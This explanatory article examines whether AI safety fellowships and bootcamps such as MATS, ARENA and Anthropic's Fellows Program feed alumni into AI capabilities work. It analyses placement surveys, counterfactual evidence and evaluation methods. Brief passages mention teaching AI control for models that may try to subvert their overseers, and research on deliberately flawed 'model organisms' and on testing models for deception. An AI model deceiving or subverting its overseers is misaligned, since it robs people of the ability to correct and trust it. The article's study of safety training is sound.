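# Do AI safety training programs supply capabilities teams? Alumni careers and the net-impact debate

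## Why might safety training produce people who build more capable AI?

AI safety is the field that tries to reduce the risk of serious harm from AI, including the loss of human control over very capable systems. Training programs are the courses, bootcamps, fellowships and mentorship schemes that bring people into the field. The technical programs mostly take people who can already program and teach them to build, train, analyze and test machine-learning models. Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general AI models, hire for much the same skills. Since at least 2023, critics have argued that some graduates therefore end up speeding up the development of the technology the programs hoped to make safer.

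The argument depends on a distinction between safety work and capabilities work. Safety work aims mainly to reduce the risk of serious harm from AI, whoever employs the person doing it. Capabilities work is research, engineering or product work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or more widely used. Almost anyone would count looking inside a model for signs of deception as safety work, while making the next model's training run faster is capabilities work. But safety work is defined by its aim and capabilities work by its effect, so a single project can be both. People in the field call such research dual-use. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) argues that the overlap has grown so large that the distinction has lost most of its meaning. Ngo did safety research at DeepMind and later worked at OpenAI, so his argument is partly an admission about his own work.

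### Who runs the programs, and who pays

MATS, originally short for Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars, is a nonprofit that matches newer researchers with established ones for ten weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. For its autumn 2026 cohort, MATS offered fellows $5,000 a month, another $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. Its mentors included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so a fellow may spend the program working for someone at a frontier lab.

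Donors fund this training. In its 2024 alumni analysis, MATS thanked Open Philanthropy (a large foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantors and several smaller donors, and wrote that it could not run upcoming programs without them. Funders classify such grants as capacity-building, their term for work that increases the number and skill of people working on a problem.

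ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London that Coefficient Giving also supports. It pays no stipend but covers travel, housing and meals.

AI labs run some of these programs themselves, which makes the trainer a likely employer too. Anthropic has put more than 200 people through its Fellows Program since early 2025, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company full-time to work on safety. It pays fellows $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, more than three times the MATS stipend. OpenAI scheduled a pilot Safety Fellowship for outside researchers from September 2026 to February 2027.

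### One syllabus, two uses

ARENA's week-by-week description of its teaching makes the overlap between safety and capabilities skills easy to see. Its eighth bootcamp, which ran from May 25 to June 26, 2026, opened with an optional week on the basics: what a neural network is, how training adjusts its internal numbers to reduce its errors, and how to program both in PyTorch, a standard programming library. Participants spent one day building GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch.

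The following week covered the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. Participants trained transformers and generated text with them. They then turned to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, where a typical exercise is to find the group of components that carries out a particular task. Interpretability has an obvious safety purpose, but this kind of exercise requires knowing how to build a transformer, and engineers who train large models for a living need the same knowledge.

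The third week covered reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a score, and shifts toward whatever scored well. Participants implemented PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and then studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the first model trains to score well on those predictions. ARENA teaches RLHF as the dominant alignment method in use today, but companies also use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that customers find pleasant to talk to. The same week included a newer variant in which the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Labs use this variant heavily to make models better at mathematics and programming.

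The next week covered evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and what it is inclined to do. To find out whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, a tester may have to build an agent, a language model connected to tools it can use over many steps. Product teams build agents too, to sell them. The week also covered AI control, methods for getting useful work out of a model even if it is trying to subvert its overseers. These methods have a less direct commercial use. The course ended with a week of individual projects and career advice.

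ARENA participants rated their skills out of ten before and after the course. On average they went from 2.9 to 7.6 at building a PPO agent, from 4.6 to 8.5 at implementing RLHF, and from 4.5 to 8.3 at designing and building a language-model agent. These are self-assessments, and they don't indicate the skill of a senior engineer. Participants also guessed that learning the whole course alone would have taken them about 9.6 weeks. If that is right, ARENA saves a motivated programmer roughly a month, which is a small benefit to any lab that hires them. But the estimate assumes that participants would have been motivated to study alone. One participant said the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", and people like that might not have learned the material at all without the course.

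ARENA states that its skills apply to both safety and general AI development, and it tries to select people who will choose safety. Anthropic's Fellows Program, by contrast, has opened to both kinds of work. In the posting for its 2026 cohorts that closed in January, Anthropic described a program to accelerate AI safety research and looked for people "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". By midyear it had expanded the program to five tracks, including machine-learning systems and reinforcement learning, and for all of them it looked for people motivated by "making sure AI is safe and beneficial for society as a whole".

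In the newer posting, Anthropic told applicants to expect "significant overlap in the types of skills and responsibilities" and said it would consider each candidate for every track by default. Possible projects in the reinforcement learning track include building environments (practice tasks with scoring), some to improve the capabilities of Claude, Anthropic's model, and others for safety-related tasks. Anthropic calls some of the projects "capabilities-focused" and plans to separate the two kinds of application in future rounds. It kept both newer tracks for the cohort due to start in January 2027, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, a university careers notice. A fellow can therefore now join a program that began as safety training and spend all four months on capabilities work.

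### Four routes from training to capabilities work

Some graduates of independent programs go straight to a capabilities or product team. In a 2024 MATS survey, one alumnus described their current work as "Pretraining team at Anthropic" and another as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. This is clearly capabilities work, though the second alumnus was evidently doing alignment work too. Pay is one reason to expect such moves. A commenter on Ngo's essay thought a capabilities job would very likely pay ten times their current income, though they did not want one.

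Others may take a safety job and later move to a capabilities team. In its retrospective on the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS expressed sympathy with the worry that well-intentioned young researchers at labs "might experience value drift", a gradual change in what they care about. The clearest examples are senior people. Ngo recounts that the person who ran OpenAI's safety team led the effort to scale up GPT-3, and that a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. People at both companies defended the scaling partly by arguing that good safety research needs strong models to study, so those involved might well deny that they had changed sides. These cases are evidence that safety researchers sometimes make this move. But both projects were under way before MATS ran its first cohort in the winter of 2021–22, so they don't show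 how often program graduates do the same.

People also move from capabilities work to safety. MATS knew of an alumnus who joined a lab's capabilities team and transferred to safety projects as soon as they could. In *Switching to AI Safety*, Irpan (2024) describes moving to Google DeepMind's safety team after eight years on its robotics team. A count of graduates by first job would miss moves in either direction.

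A graduate could also spend a whole career in safety research and still advance capabilities, if the research makes the product better. RLHF is the standard example. Researchers who cared about alignment developed it at OpenAI as a step toward supervising more capable systems, and their work led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI's human raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. Ngo traces ChatGPT to this work and to WebGPT, a browsing model that some alignment researchers worked on, partly on the argument that a model able to look things up would be more honest. ChatGPT then drew many billions of dollars into the field. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, disputes that the technique mattered very much to ChatGPT's impact. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical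 safety research* argues more generally that methods for inspecting and aligning models can support engineering and product development.

The remaining route is to found or join a new AI company. One of the alumni MATS surveyed in 2024 was "Co-founding for-profit AI safety company with a product". Another was at a startup incubator, working on "AI safety-boosting startups", but also ticked the box for AI capabilities. That seems fair, because a tool that finds faults in AI systems may both prevent accidents and let customers deploy more AI sooner, and its founder cannot easily know in advance which effect will be larger. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, so more graduates will probably face this uncertainty. A much bigger precedent predates the programs. Ngo notes that one of DeepMind's founders had given talks warning about the risks of very general AI before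 starting the company.

### The criticism and the number of people involved

In May 2023 MATS published a reply to its critics, *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, which began by summarizing their criticisms. Critics said that programs were producing more aspiring researchers than there were jobs, "driving the wheel of AI hype and progress" by encouraging talent that ended up in capabilities, and diluting the field's thinking with newcomers who were naive or too ready to defer. MATS then restated the second criticism more precisely, as the claim that its program draws people into AI and machine learning who would otherwise have done something else, and that this is harmful because they add to capabilities research and hype.

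That claim has two parts, and someone could accept either without the other. The first is about cause, and depends on what would have happened without the program. A graduate who would have joined a pretraining team anyway doesn't count against MATS. The second is that extra people in AI do harm. Hype could do some of that harm even if every graduate stayed in safety, since a field that visibly attracts talented people also attracts investors and students. MATS called the concerns "real and important" but thought most of its own fellows would have ended up in AI regardless. The claim as worded here comes from MATS, which is itself a target of the criticism. Ngo's version, three years later, is much harsher, though it is about the record of alignment researchers at the labs rather than the training programs.

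The shortage of safety jobs makes trainees more likely to end up in capabilities work. Someone with new machine-learning skills and no offer from a safety team will look for work elsewhere. Safety organizations mostly need senior researchers who can work without much supervision, but many of the people finishing fellowships are junior.

There are also far more fellows now than when MATS wrote its reply. MATS's first four cohorts, which ended in summer 2023, had about 157 alumni, judging by the response rate it gave for its survey. One estimate from spring 2026 is that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish technical research programs across the field that year. The number of distinct people may be lower, because fellows often do one program after another; ARENA counts going on to MATS among its alumni's successes. Without adjusting for that overlap, each one percent of fellows who move into capabilities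 work amounts to 20 to 25 people a year.

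## How many alumni go into capabilities work?

Published figures for the share of alumni in capabilities work range from 1.4% to about 11%, both for MATS. The 1.4% comes from a survey MATS ran in 2024, and the 11% from a forum comment about two years later, apparently by a MATS staff member. A separate dataset covering nine programs gives 4.5%, though its category only roughly matches capabilities work. The figures differ partly because they cover different groups of people. The true share for MATS is probably closer to 11%.

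### The 2024 MATS survey

In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It received replies from 72 of them (46%) and published the results on September 30, 2024. Asked about their current work, 49% (about 35 people) said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control, 29% (about 21) said they were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% (one person) said they were working or interning on AI capabilities. The other 15 or so were doing something else.

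MATS originally put the share of alumni in capabilities work at 7%, or five people. It then found that two of the five had not completed the program before winter 2023–24, so they were outside the cohorts it was analyzing. Two of the remaining three had first filled in the survey in September 2024, too late for the data behind the charts and percentages. That left one person out of 72. MATS kept the job descriptions of all three in the text "for full transparency".

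Adding the two late replies gives 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS thought this would be misleading because several other alumni of the same cohorts had also replied late and would have to be counted too. That objection is reasonable, but even ten more late replies, none from people in capabilities work, would only lower the share to 3 out of 84, or 3.6%. Given what MATS knew when it published, about 4% is therefore a better summary than 1.4%.

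It is less clear that all three people described earlier, the two Anthropic employees and the person at a startup incubator, belong in the count. A strict reader might count only the employee who mentioned pretraining, while a less strict reader might count both employees.

Alumni also classified their own work in the survey and could choose more than one category. A reader asked MATS whether "alignment/control" included safety roles at the labs, and what percentage of alumni had gone to work at labs in any role. MATS answered that people on labs' safety teams had generally chosen alignment and control, and that some had also chosen capabilities. It could not tell from the survey what percentage of all alumni had gone to work at labs. Someone who spends half the week on RLHF for a commercial chatbot could honestly have chosen alignment alone, and would then be missing from the capabilities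 figure.

### Why the survey could be too low

With so few people in the capabilities group, chance could have changed the result a lot. If the 72 respondents were a random sample of a larger group, one person in capabilities work would give a 95% confidence interval of almost zero to 7.5% for the true share. Three people out of 74 would give an interval of about 1% to 11%.

The respondents weren't a random sample, though. About 85 alumni did not reply in time, and their careers may have gone differently. Alumni who had joined a capabilities team might not want to tell the safety program that trained them, or might have lost touch with it. Others may have ignored the survey because they were busy with safety work. For the true share across all 157 or so alumni to be 10%, about 15 of the 85 would need to have been in capabilities work. That is more than one in six, a much higher rate than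 among those who replied, so non-response alone probably can't explain a 10% share, though it could easily explain a few percentage points.

The survey may also miss later career changes, because it reached alumni between about six months and two and a half years after they finished, when many had not settled into a career. More than a quarter of respondents were independent researchers, and many people in that position live on short grants. One alumnus had been applying for safety jobs "for years now" and found working on short-term grants too stressful. When MATS asked what support would help, 39% of alumni said job recommendations. Some of these people will have found safety jobs since then, but others may have taken whatever machine-learning job they could get, and the survey would still show them as safety researchers.

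Even a safety job at a lab can lead to other work. One respondent was about to join an Anthropic team that builds "model organisms", models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it. The respondent wanted to contribute to alignment, build savings and gain experience of "frontier scaling lab engineering". These are ordinary reasons to take a job, but that experience gives people more options afterward, including on capabilities teams, and a single survey can't show which they will take.

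MATS followed a smaller group of people for a few months. After the ten-week program, fellows can apply to continue their research for another four months, and 36 did so between April and July 2024. MATS heard from 18 of them about five months after the extension ended. Of these 18, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, 22% were doing some safety-related work, and 17% (three people) had not found a job. One person had joined a frontier lab in a technical role outside safety.

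One person out of 18 is far too few to estimate a rate from. Most of the fellows in the extension had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and succeeded. Several had tried and failed. The one person who did join a lab was not doing safety work. This fits the worry that a shortage of safety jobs pushes people toward other teams, although a technical role outside safety could be something like general infrastructure.

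### Headline placement rates

Programs usually advertise the share of alumni who work in safety, which doesn't show what the rest are doing. *Apply to MATS 9.0*, a 2025 call for applications, reported that 80% of pre-2025 graduates were working on "AI safety/security", and *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gave about the same figure. The table below compares the 80% figure with MATS's other placement figures and the one for Anthropic's Fellows Program.

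| Figure | Share in safety work | People covered | Capabilities jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 78%, including independent researchers | 72 alumni of the first four cohorts | 1.4%, or about 4% with late replies |
| MATS extension follow-up, December 2024 | 61% full-time, 22% partly | 18 of 36 fellows | One frontier-lab job outside safety |
| MATS call for applicants, 2025 | 80% | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | No figure |
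| Anthropic Fellows Program, 2026 | Over 35% joined Anthropic to work on safety | Fellows from past cohorts | No figure |

If the 80% figure is right and nobody in that group also does capabilities work, at most 20% of alumni work in capabilities. The true number could be anywhere below that, since the other 20% also includes students, people between jobs and people who have left AI. The small rise from 78% to 80% doesn't show that more alumni are staying in the field, because "safety/security" is a broader label than the 2024 survey's "alignment and control".

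MATS also reported that more than 200 alumni work on safety or security at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organization RAND and several nonprofits. This total combines companies that build frontier models with organizations that test or study them, so it doesn't show how many alumni work at frontier labs, the subject of most of the disagreement. MATS similarly groups founders together, reporting that 10% of pre-2025 graduates had co-founded an active AI safety or security startup. Alumni sometimes label such startups as capabilities work, as the earlier example of the incubator shows.

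Anthropic's figure covers only fellows who joined the company full-time to work on safety. It excludes anyone who joined one of the company's capabilities teams. It also excludes anyone who took a safety job elsewhere, so the other 65% did not necessarily leave safety. The missing capabilities count matters more now that the program offers capabilities projects.

MATS at least publishes a figure for alumni who go into capabilities work, and corrects it when it is wrong. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an audit of 17 programs, describes MATS as one of the most transparent.

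### The eight-to-one figure

The highest figure, about three MATS alumni going into capabilities work for every 100 in safety jobs, comes from a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay that encourages more people to run such programs. The commenter calculated it from the 2024 survey results, leaving out independent researchers, in reply to someone who worried that these programs feed people into capabilities work. The discussion seems to date from March 2026.

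Another reply was much less reassuring. Its writer, presumably a member of MATS since they called its graduates "our alumni", cited "longitudinal MATS career data", meaning data that follow the same people over time. According to these data, eight alumni worked in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role.

Of the alumni who work in either safety or capabilities, then, one in nine (11%) is in capabilities. This share leaves out alumni who do neither. MATS reports that 80% of all alumni work in safety and security. One-eighth of that is 10%, so about 10% of all alumni would be in capabilities work and another 10% would be doing something else. This estimate assumes that both figures cover roughly the same people and define safety in the same way, which MATS has not confirmed.

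Either way, the figure is several times the survey's 1.4%. Some of the difference may come from how alumni were counted. The 2026 comment is about alumni "employed" in roles, which may exclude independent researchers, and removing them from the survey changes its results considerably. The next table shows the survey's numbers as ratios.

| Way of counting | Safety | Capabilities | Ratio | Capabilities as share of both |
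|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 survey, including independent researchers | 56 | 1 | 56 to 1 | 1.8% |
| 2024 survey, safety jobs only | 35 | 1 | 35 to 1 | 2.8% |
| Including independent researchers, plus the two late capabilities replies | 56 | 3 | 19 to 1 | 5.1% |
| Safety jobs only, plus the two late capabilities replies | 35 | 3 | 12 to 1 | 7.9% |
| 2026 comment | Not given | Not given | 8 to 1 | 11.1% |

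The two rows with late replies somewhat overstate the capabilities share because they leave out safety workers who also replied late. Even so, the same survey can produce a ratio of 56 to 1 or 12 to 1, depending on who is counted. With numbers this small, the remaining difference between 12 to 1 and 8 to 1 could be chance.

There are also reasons to think the true share is higher than the survey suggested. Tracking careers catches people who never answer surveys. In 2024 MATS told the reader who had asked about lab jobs that it was researching where each alumnus had ended up, because the survey data were incomplete and the information was usually public. The 8 to 1 figure may come from that work. It would also reflect two more years in which alumni could change jobs, and it may include later, larger cohorts, whose members might have chosen differently from the early ones.

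Tracking alumni can also produce errors, because someone has to decide from the outside whether each job is a safety job, and titles don't always make this clear. The survey respondent who was joining the model organisms team described the new position as "Member of Technical Staff", which doesn't mention safety, so a researcher who relied on titles could misclassify that person. The comment also doesn't define a capabilities role, which might mean only work on teams that build frontier models, or any job that involves making AI products.

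For MATS, the 8-to-1 ratio still deserves more weight than the survey because it is more recent, it seems to be based on career records, and MATS had no obvious reason to make itself look worse. But the ratio comes from one sentence in a comment thread, with no total number of people, no list of cohorts and no information on who classified the alumni. In 2026 MATS wrote that it was working on an updated impact analysis. If that analysis includes the numbers behind the ratio, readers could check how much of the gap with the survey is real.

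### A count across nine programs

To find out where fellows had gone, Christopher Clay examined the profiles of 647 current participants and alumni of nine late-stage fellowships, meaning those that could lead directly to a job. About a third of them, 218, came from MATS. The next largest groups were the 118 from GovAI, which works on AI governance, and the 84 from ERA, which trains people for both technical and governance work.

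A reader asked what proportion of these people worked for the labs that build frontier models, in which roles, and how many worked on capabilities. Clay estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, excluding those explicitly on safety teams.

This figure approximates the number of capabilities workers. It is inflated by people at frontier labs who work on policy, communications or operations, and it may also include safety researchers whose profiles don't name their team. But it misses people who do capabilities work elsewhere, such as at a startup or a large technology company that isn't a frontier lab, and people on teams with "safety" in the name whose work mainly improves the product.

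The mix of programs probably lowers the figure too. GovAI, Talos and IAPS mainly prepare people for policy and governance, and Tarbell trains journalists. Together they account for 213 of the profiles, about a third, and few of their graduates would have the skills for a pretraining team. If none of Clay's 30 people came from these four programs, the share for the other five would be about 7%. That is probably an overestimate, since frontier labs hire policy staff and Clay's category would include them. But 7% is closer than 4.5% to the 10% implied by the recent MATS figures.

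Current participants also lower the share of alumni in capabilities work, because they count toward the total but have not yet had a chance to take a capabilities job after their fellowship. The same is true of people who have gone from one fellowship to the next. In Clay's data, 11.1% of people did another fellowship after the one that put them in the dataset, and for ERA it was 20.2%. Someone who does two or three programs in a row can look like a success for safety training for a year or more before their first job.

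Clay made the estimate quickly as part of a summer research project, using AI tools to extract the information and personal judgment to decide who was working in safety. When a reader was surprised by how many people Clay had counted as working in AI safety, Clay replied that there had been no formal definition and admitted to "eyeballing it a bit". Clay asked people to treat the results as a rough indication of direction. Clay shares the raw data only on request because the profiles contain personal information. Someone with access could fairly easily sort the 30 people by company and role, which is the breakdown that the reader who had asked about frontier labs wanted.

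### From percentages to people

Because the programs have grown, even small percentages could amount to many people. If 2,000 to 2,500 fellows finish technical research programs in 2026, as estimated in the previous section, and 12.4% of them have already finished another program, as in Clay's data, roughly 1,750 to 2,200 will be new. If 4.5% of these new fellows eventually went to frontier labs outside the safety teams, as in Clay's estimate, that would be about 80 to 100 people from a single year's fellows. At the 10% implied by the MATS figures, 175 to 220 would end up in capabilities work.

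These numbers are rough because they are based on rates from earlier, mostly smaller cohorts, and the programs they cover may recruit differently. They also depend on MATS being typical of technical programs, but its graduates may find it easier than most to get hired by a lab. Some of these people would have taken the same jobs without any program.

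## What would the alumni have done without the programs?

Judging a program requires estimating the counterfactual, meaning what its alumni would have done without it. Placement rates and counts of capabilities hires don't measure this. Suppose that 80 of a program's 100 alumni work in AI safety and 10 work in capabilities. If 75 of the 80 were already heading for safety jobs, the program added at most five people to the field. If all 10 of the others would have joined a capabilities team anyway, the program added nobody to capabilities work.

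### Two questions about every hire

Laura Thomas-Walters, the evaluation specialist behind the 2026 audit of 17 programs, argues that a placement makes the field bigger only if the person would not have got there without the program and nobody equally good would have filled the job. Otherwise, the program has "moved a person around rather than adding one".

Thomas-Walters's two questions are about safety jobs, but they also apply to how much a capabilities hire counts against a program. A lab that would have hired someone just as good gains little from one more applicant. Defenders of the programs sometimes argue that the capabilities hires would have happened anyway, while counting every safety hire as a success. That is inconsistent unless they can explain why the answers differ between capabilities and safety jobs.

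A program might well affect a participant's chance of a safety career differently from their chance of a capabilities career. A doctoral student in machine learning has an obvious route into industry, whereas safety research has fewer employers and less familiar ways in. A program might therefore change such a student's chance of a safety career a lot and their chance of a capabilities career very little. For someone who was writing ordinary business software, it could raise both.

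A program can also reduce capabilities work. If an engineer who would have spent years improving a company's models goes into safety research instead, the company loses that engineer, though it may find a replacement. Alumni counts don't show this loss, because they record the engineer only as one more safety researcher.

### What the programs publish

Thomas-Walters searched the 17 programs' published results for evidence of what alumni would have done otherwise. The programs included MATS, ARENA, Anthropic's Fellows Program and BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses. None had published results for a comparison group, whether rejected applicants, a matched set of similar people or a randomly assigned control group. The programs that addressed the question had only asked their participants.

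Only two of the 17 gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, only one gave its full cost per outcome, and none had defined success before a cohort began. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, reported that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" but didn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates the percentage was based on. LASR Labs, a London research program, reported only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni were in safety or security.

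Most of these programs are small and last less than six months, and Thomas-Walters acknowledges that few of their staff have any training in evaluation. But evaluations of other job training programs commonly use comparison groups. Generation, a charity that trains people for work in 17 countries, reports that an independent evaluation of its French programs found its learners 2.3 times more likely than a comparison group to find a job within six months.

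ML4Good, which runs eight-day residential bootcamps for people who want to work on AI risk, responded quickly to the audit by publishing an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good said the assessment included a response rate, an attempt to estimate outcomes for people who hadn't replied, and the full cost per outcome. It had chosen its outcome measures before surveying alumni, though after the cohorts had run. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next cohort.

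### What participants say they would have done

Without a comparison group, the best evidence is participants' backgrounds and statements. MATS argued in 2023 that most of its fellows would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway, noting that the median fellow was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. Only 10% were undergraduates, and mentors generally chose people who were technically strong and already involved in AI.

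This makes it unlikely that MATS introduced many people to machine learning. But "AI or machine learning" is a broad category. A physics student who uses neural networks to sort telescope images contributes almost nothing to frontier AI. If that student instead learns to train language models at a safety program and then joins a frontier lab, the program has helped produce a capabilities researcher, even though the student would have worked in machine learning either way.

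The same reply gives some reason to doubt the programs' effect on safety careers. MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth, in AI safety Slack groups, and on forums and job boards that people interested in AI risk already read. Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI safety courses, said in 2024 that "people take your course because they're already interested in the topic".

MATS has asked fellows directly about their alternatives. At the start of the winter 2023–24 program, which had 63 fellows, MATS asked them to complete the sentence "If MATS didn't exist, this winter I would most likely be…". The most common answers were:

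| Most likely alternative | Share of fellows |
|---|---|
| Independent alignment research without a mentor | 24% |
| A job at a technology company, outside alignment | 21% |
| Independent alignment research with a mentor | 13% |
| Taking classes | 13% |

Fellows were told to pick one category, although MATS describes the question in its summary as allowing several answers. If each fellow picked one, 37% expected to be doing alignment research that winter even without MATS. MATS gave them better conditions for work they had already chosen.

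The 21% who named a technology company, about 13 people, matter most to the capabilities debate, and their answers could support either side. One fellow's alternative was "Day job, machine learning research engineer to publish papers/develop products", and another would probably have sought a research engineering job at an AI lab, though they weren't sure this was realistic. If people like these went on to safety careers, MATS may have taken talent away from capabilities work. A third would have been "Working a regular software development job". If that person later joined a capabilities team, MATS would bear some responsibility. Since MATS did not publish these answers alongside each person's later career, outsiders can't tell which happened more often.

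The question also covered only one winter. Someone who expected to spend it writing software might have applied for safety jobs in the spring.

Alumni accounts are similarly mixed. In MATS's 2024 survey, one wrote "If not for MATS I likely wouldn't have gone into technical research", and put the chance that this was a good thing at under 70%. That doubt is very close to the critics' worry. Another had left a job as a machine-learning engineer and thought they would probably have become a better engineer by staying, so MATS may have prepared them less well for a capabilities job than their old job would have. The founder of Apollo Research, a safety organization that tests models for deception, said Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". If that is right, MATS produced a large safety benefit that a count of jobs would understate.

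Alumni also report benefits that could help them get either safety or capabilities jobs. MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. According to an unsigned MATS analysis, 32 people credited the program with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Better skills and a stronger résumé would help with almost any technical employer. Connections and references probably help more with safety jobs, although mentors at frontier labs may also know the capabilities teams there.

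### The alumni who would have come unpaid

In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks this may be the most significant finding in MATS's report, because people who would do a research fellowship unpaid are the ones most likely to have entered alignment research on their own. MATS may therefore be good at picking committed people and be mistaking their later success for an effect of the program.

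The inference is plausible but weaker than it looks. People willing to come for free value the program highly, perhaps because they can't get the same mentor or collaborators elsewhere. In that case MATS would be making a large difference to them. In an earlier survey, 35% had said they would come unpaid. When MATS followed up, some alumni explained that they had savings, other funding or jobs to return to. Others mentioned the free housing, office and food, which they would still have received without a stipend.

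MATS noted that alumni were also answering after finding out how useful the program was, and that the survey could not reach people the stipend had failed to attract. So the 30% figure is good evidence that many fellows arrive strongly motivated. It doesn't show how many would have had the same careers without MATS, and it isn't evidence about the other 70%.

### An outside evaluation of AI Safety Camp

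One program in the audit, AI Safety Camp, had commissioned an external assessment and published it in full. The camp is part-time and now online, and its participants work in small teams on a research project under a more experienced lead. Its organizers paid Arb Research, a consultancy, $10,000 for the assessment, which Holton and Yagudin published in January 2024 as *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*.

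They researched the careers of 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. They found 21 who had no earlier publications on AI or AI safety and had since published something other than their camp project or its continuation. Excluding those with previous research experience in AI or a related field left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. They also surveyed participants from all camps, and 24 replied, about 10% of the total. Four respondents called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment work, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking.

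Four out of 24 is 17%, but people with strong feelings about a program are more likely to answer a survey about it. If the camp had been pivotal for none of those who didn't reply, the rate would be four out of 249, or 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin estimated, with 70% confidence, that 5–10% became safety researchers who would not have done so otherwise. At the camp's planned budgets, that is roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per added researcher.

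By contrast, 17 of the 24 survey respondents (71%) were working on AI safety or had a side project in it. A program could have advertised that as its placement rate, but the estimated effect is only about a tenth as large. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different groups and the 71% includes side projects. The ratio may also not hold for MATS, which takes people at a later stage and gives them much more support.

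The assessment's weaknesses are at least visible to readers. Two of Arb's directors had attended the camp, and the camp's organizers could comment on a draft. The assessment had no comparison group, so it can't rule out that some of the eight would have switched to safety research anyway. Arb also assumed from the outset that the camp had no negative effects on its participants or the field, so it didn't estimate how many people the camp had sent into capabilities work or adjust its cost per researcher for them.

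In a comment on the assessment, MATS objected to applying the same measure to its own program. It believes that much of its benefit comes from speeding up people who might have entered AI safety eventually but would have taken much longer to become competent researchers. Helping someone start two years earlier adds two years of safety work, which is less than the whole career added by recruiting someone who would never have entered the field. Training could also bring forward a capabilities career by a year or two. If AI is changing quickly, those early years might matter more than later ones in either field.

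### Comparing applicants on either side of the cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity study as a cheap way to get better evidence. Programs score their applicants and reject most of them. Applicants just above the cutoff are probably very similar to those just below it, except that only those above it got a place. If the two groups' careers then differ on average, the program is the likely cause.

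To carry out the study, researchers plot an outcome, such as whether a person works in safety, against the application score. They fit one line to the people below the cutoff and another to those above it, then measure the gap between the lines at the cutoff. The lines allow for the tendency of stronger applicants to do better whether or not they get in. If Y is the outcome, S the score and c the cutoff, the effect is:

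average Y for S just above c − average Y for S just below c

Some applicants who score above the cutoff turn down a place, and some who score below it get in. Researchers correct for this by dividing the difference in outcomes between the two groups by the difference in attendance. If crossing the cutoff raises the chance of attending from 10% to 90% and the chance of a safety job by 12 percentage points, then attending raises the chance of a safety job by 12 ÷ 0.8, or 15 points.

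The programs already hold the scores, and researchers could find most outcomes on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings without surveying anyone. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time safety work 18 months after the admission decision as the main outcome and publications as a second. Applicants did not submit their data for this purpose, so programs would need their consent or another documented legal basis, and would have to remove names before the analysis.

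The study would test the critics' claim if it added "works in capabilities" as a third outcome. In this invented example, several programs pool their records and find 100 applicants just above their cutoffs and 100 just below. Everyone admitted attends. The table shows two possible results for the rejected group.

| Work 18 months later | Admitted | Rejected, version A | Rejected, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
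| Safety | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Capabilities | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Something else | 30 | 51 | 39 |

The alumni are the same in both versions, with six in safety for every one in capabilities. In version A, the programs added 15 people to safety and six to capabilities, which is only 2.5 to one. In version B, they also added 15 to safety but reduced the number in capabilities by six. All the figures programs now publish about their alumni would fit either version.

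The comparison is fair only if admission near the cutoff depends partly on luck, and there is good evidence that it does. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior safety researchers. The average hardly moved, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale, and the researcher had initially rated one of the two strongest performers "below average". MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, an unsigned analysis of three cohorts, found that information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, and it calls fine distinctions among the top fifth of applicants "largely guesswork".

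Researchers could study the many applicants who narrowly missed admission. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. For summer 2026, according to another unsigned analysis from MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied and roughly the top 600 by score reached a final stage, where mentors ranked them. About 120 received offers and 63 more went on a waiting list.

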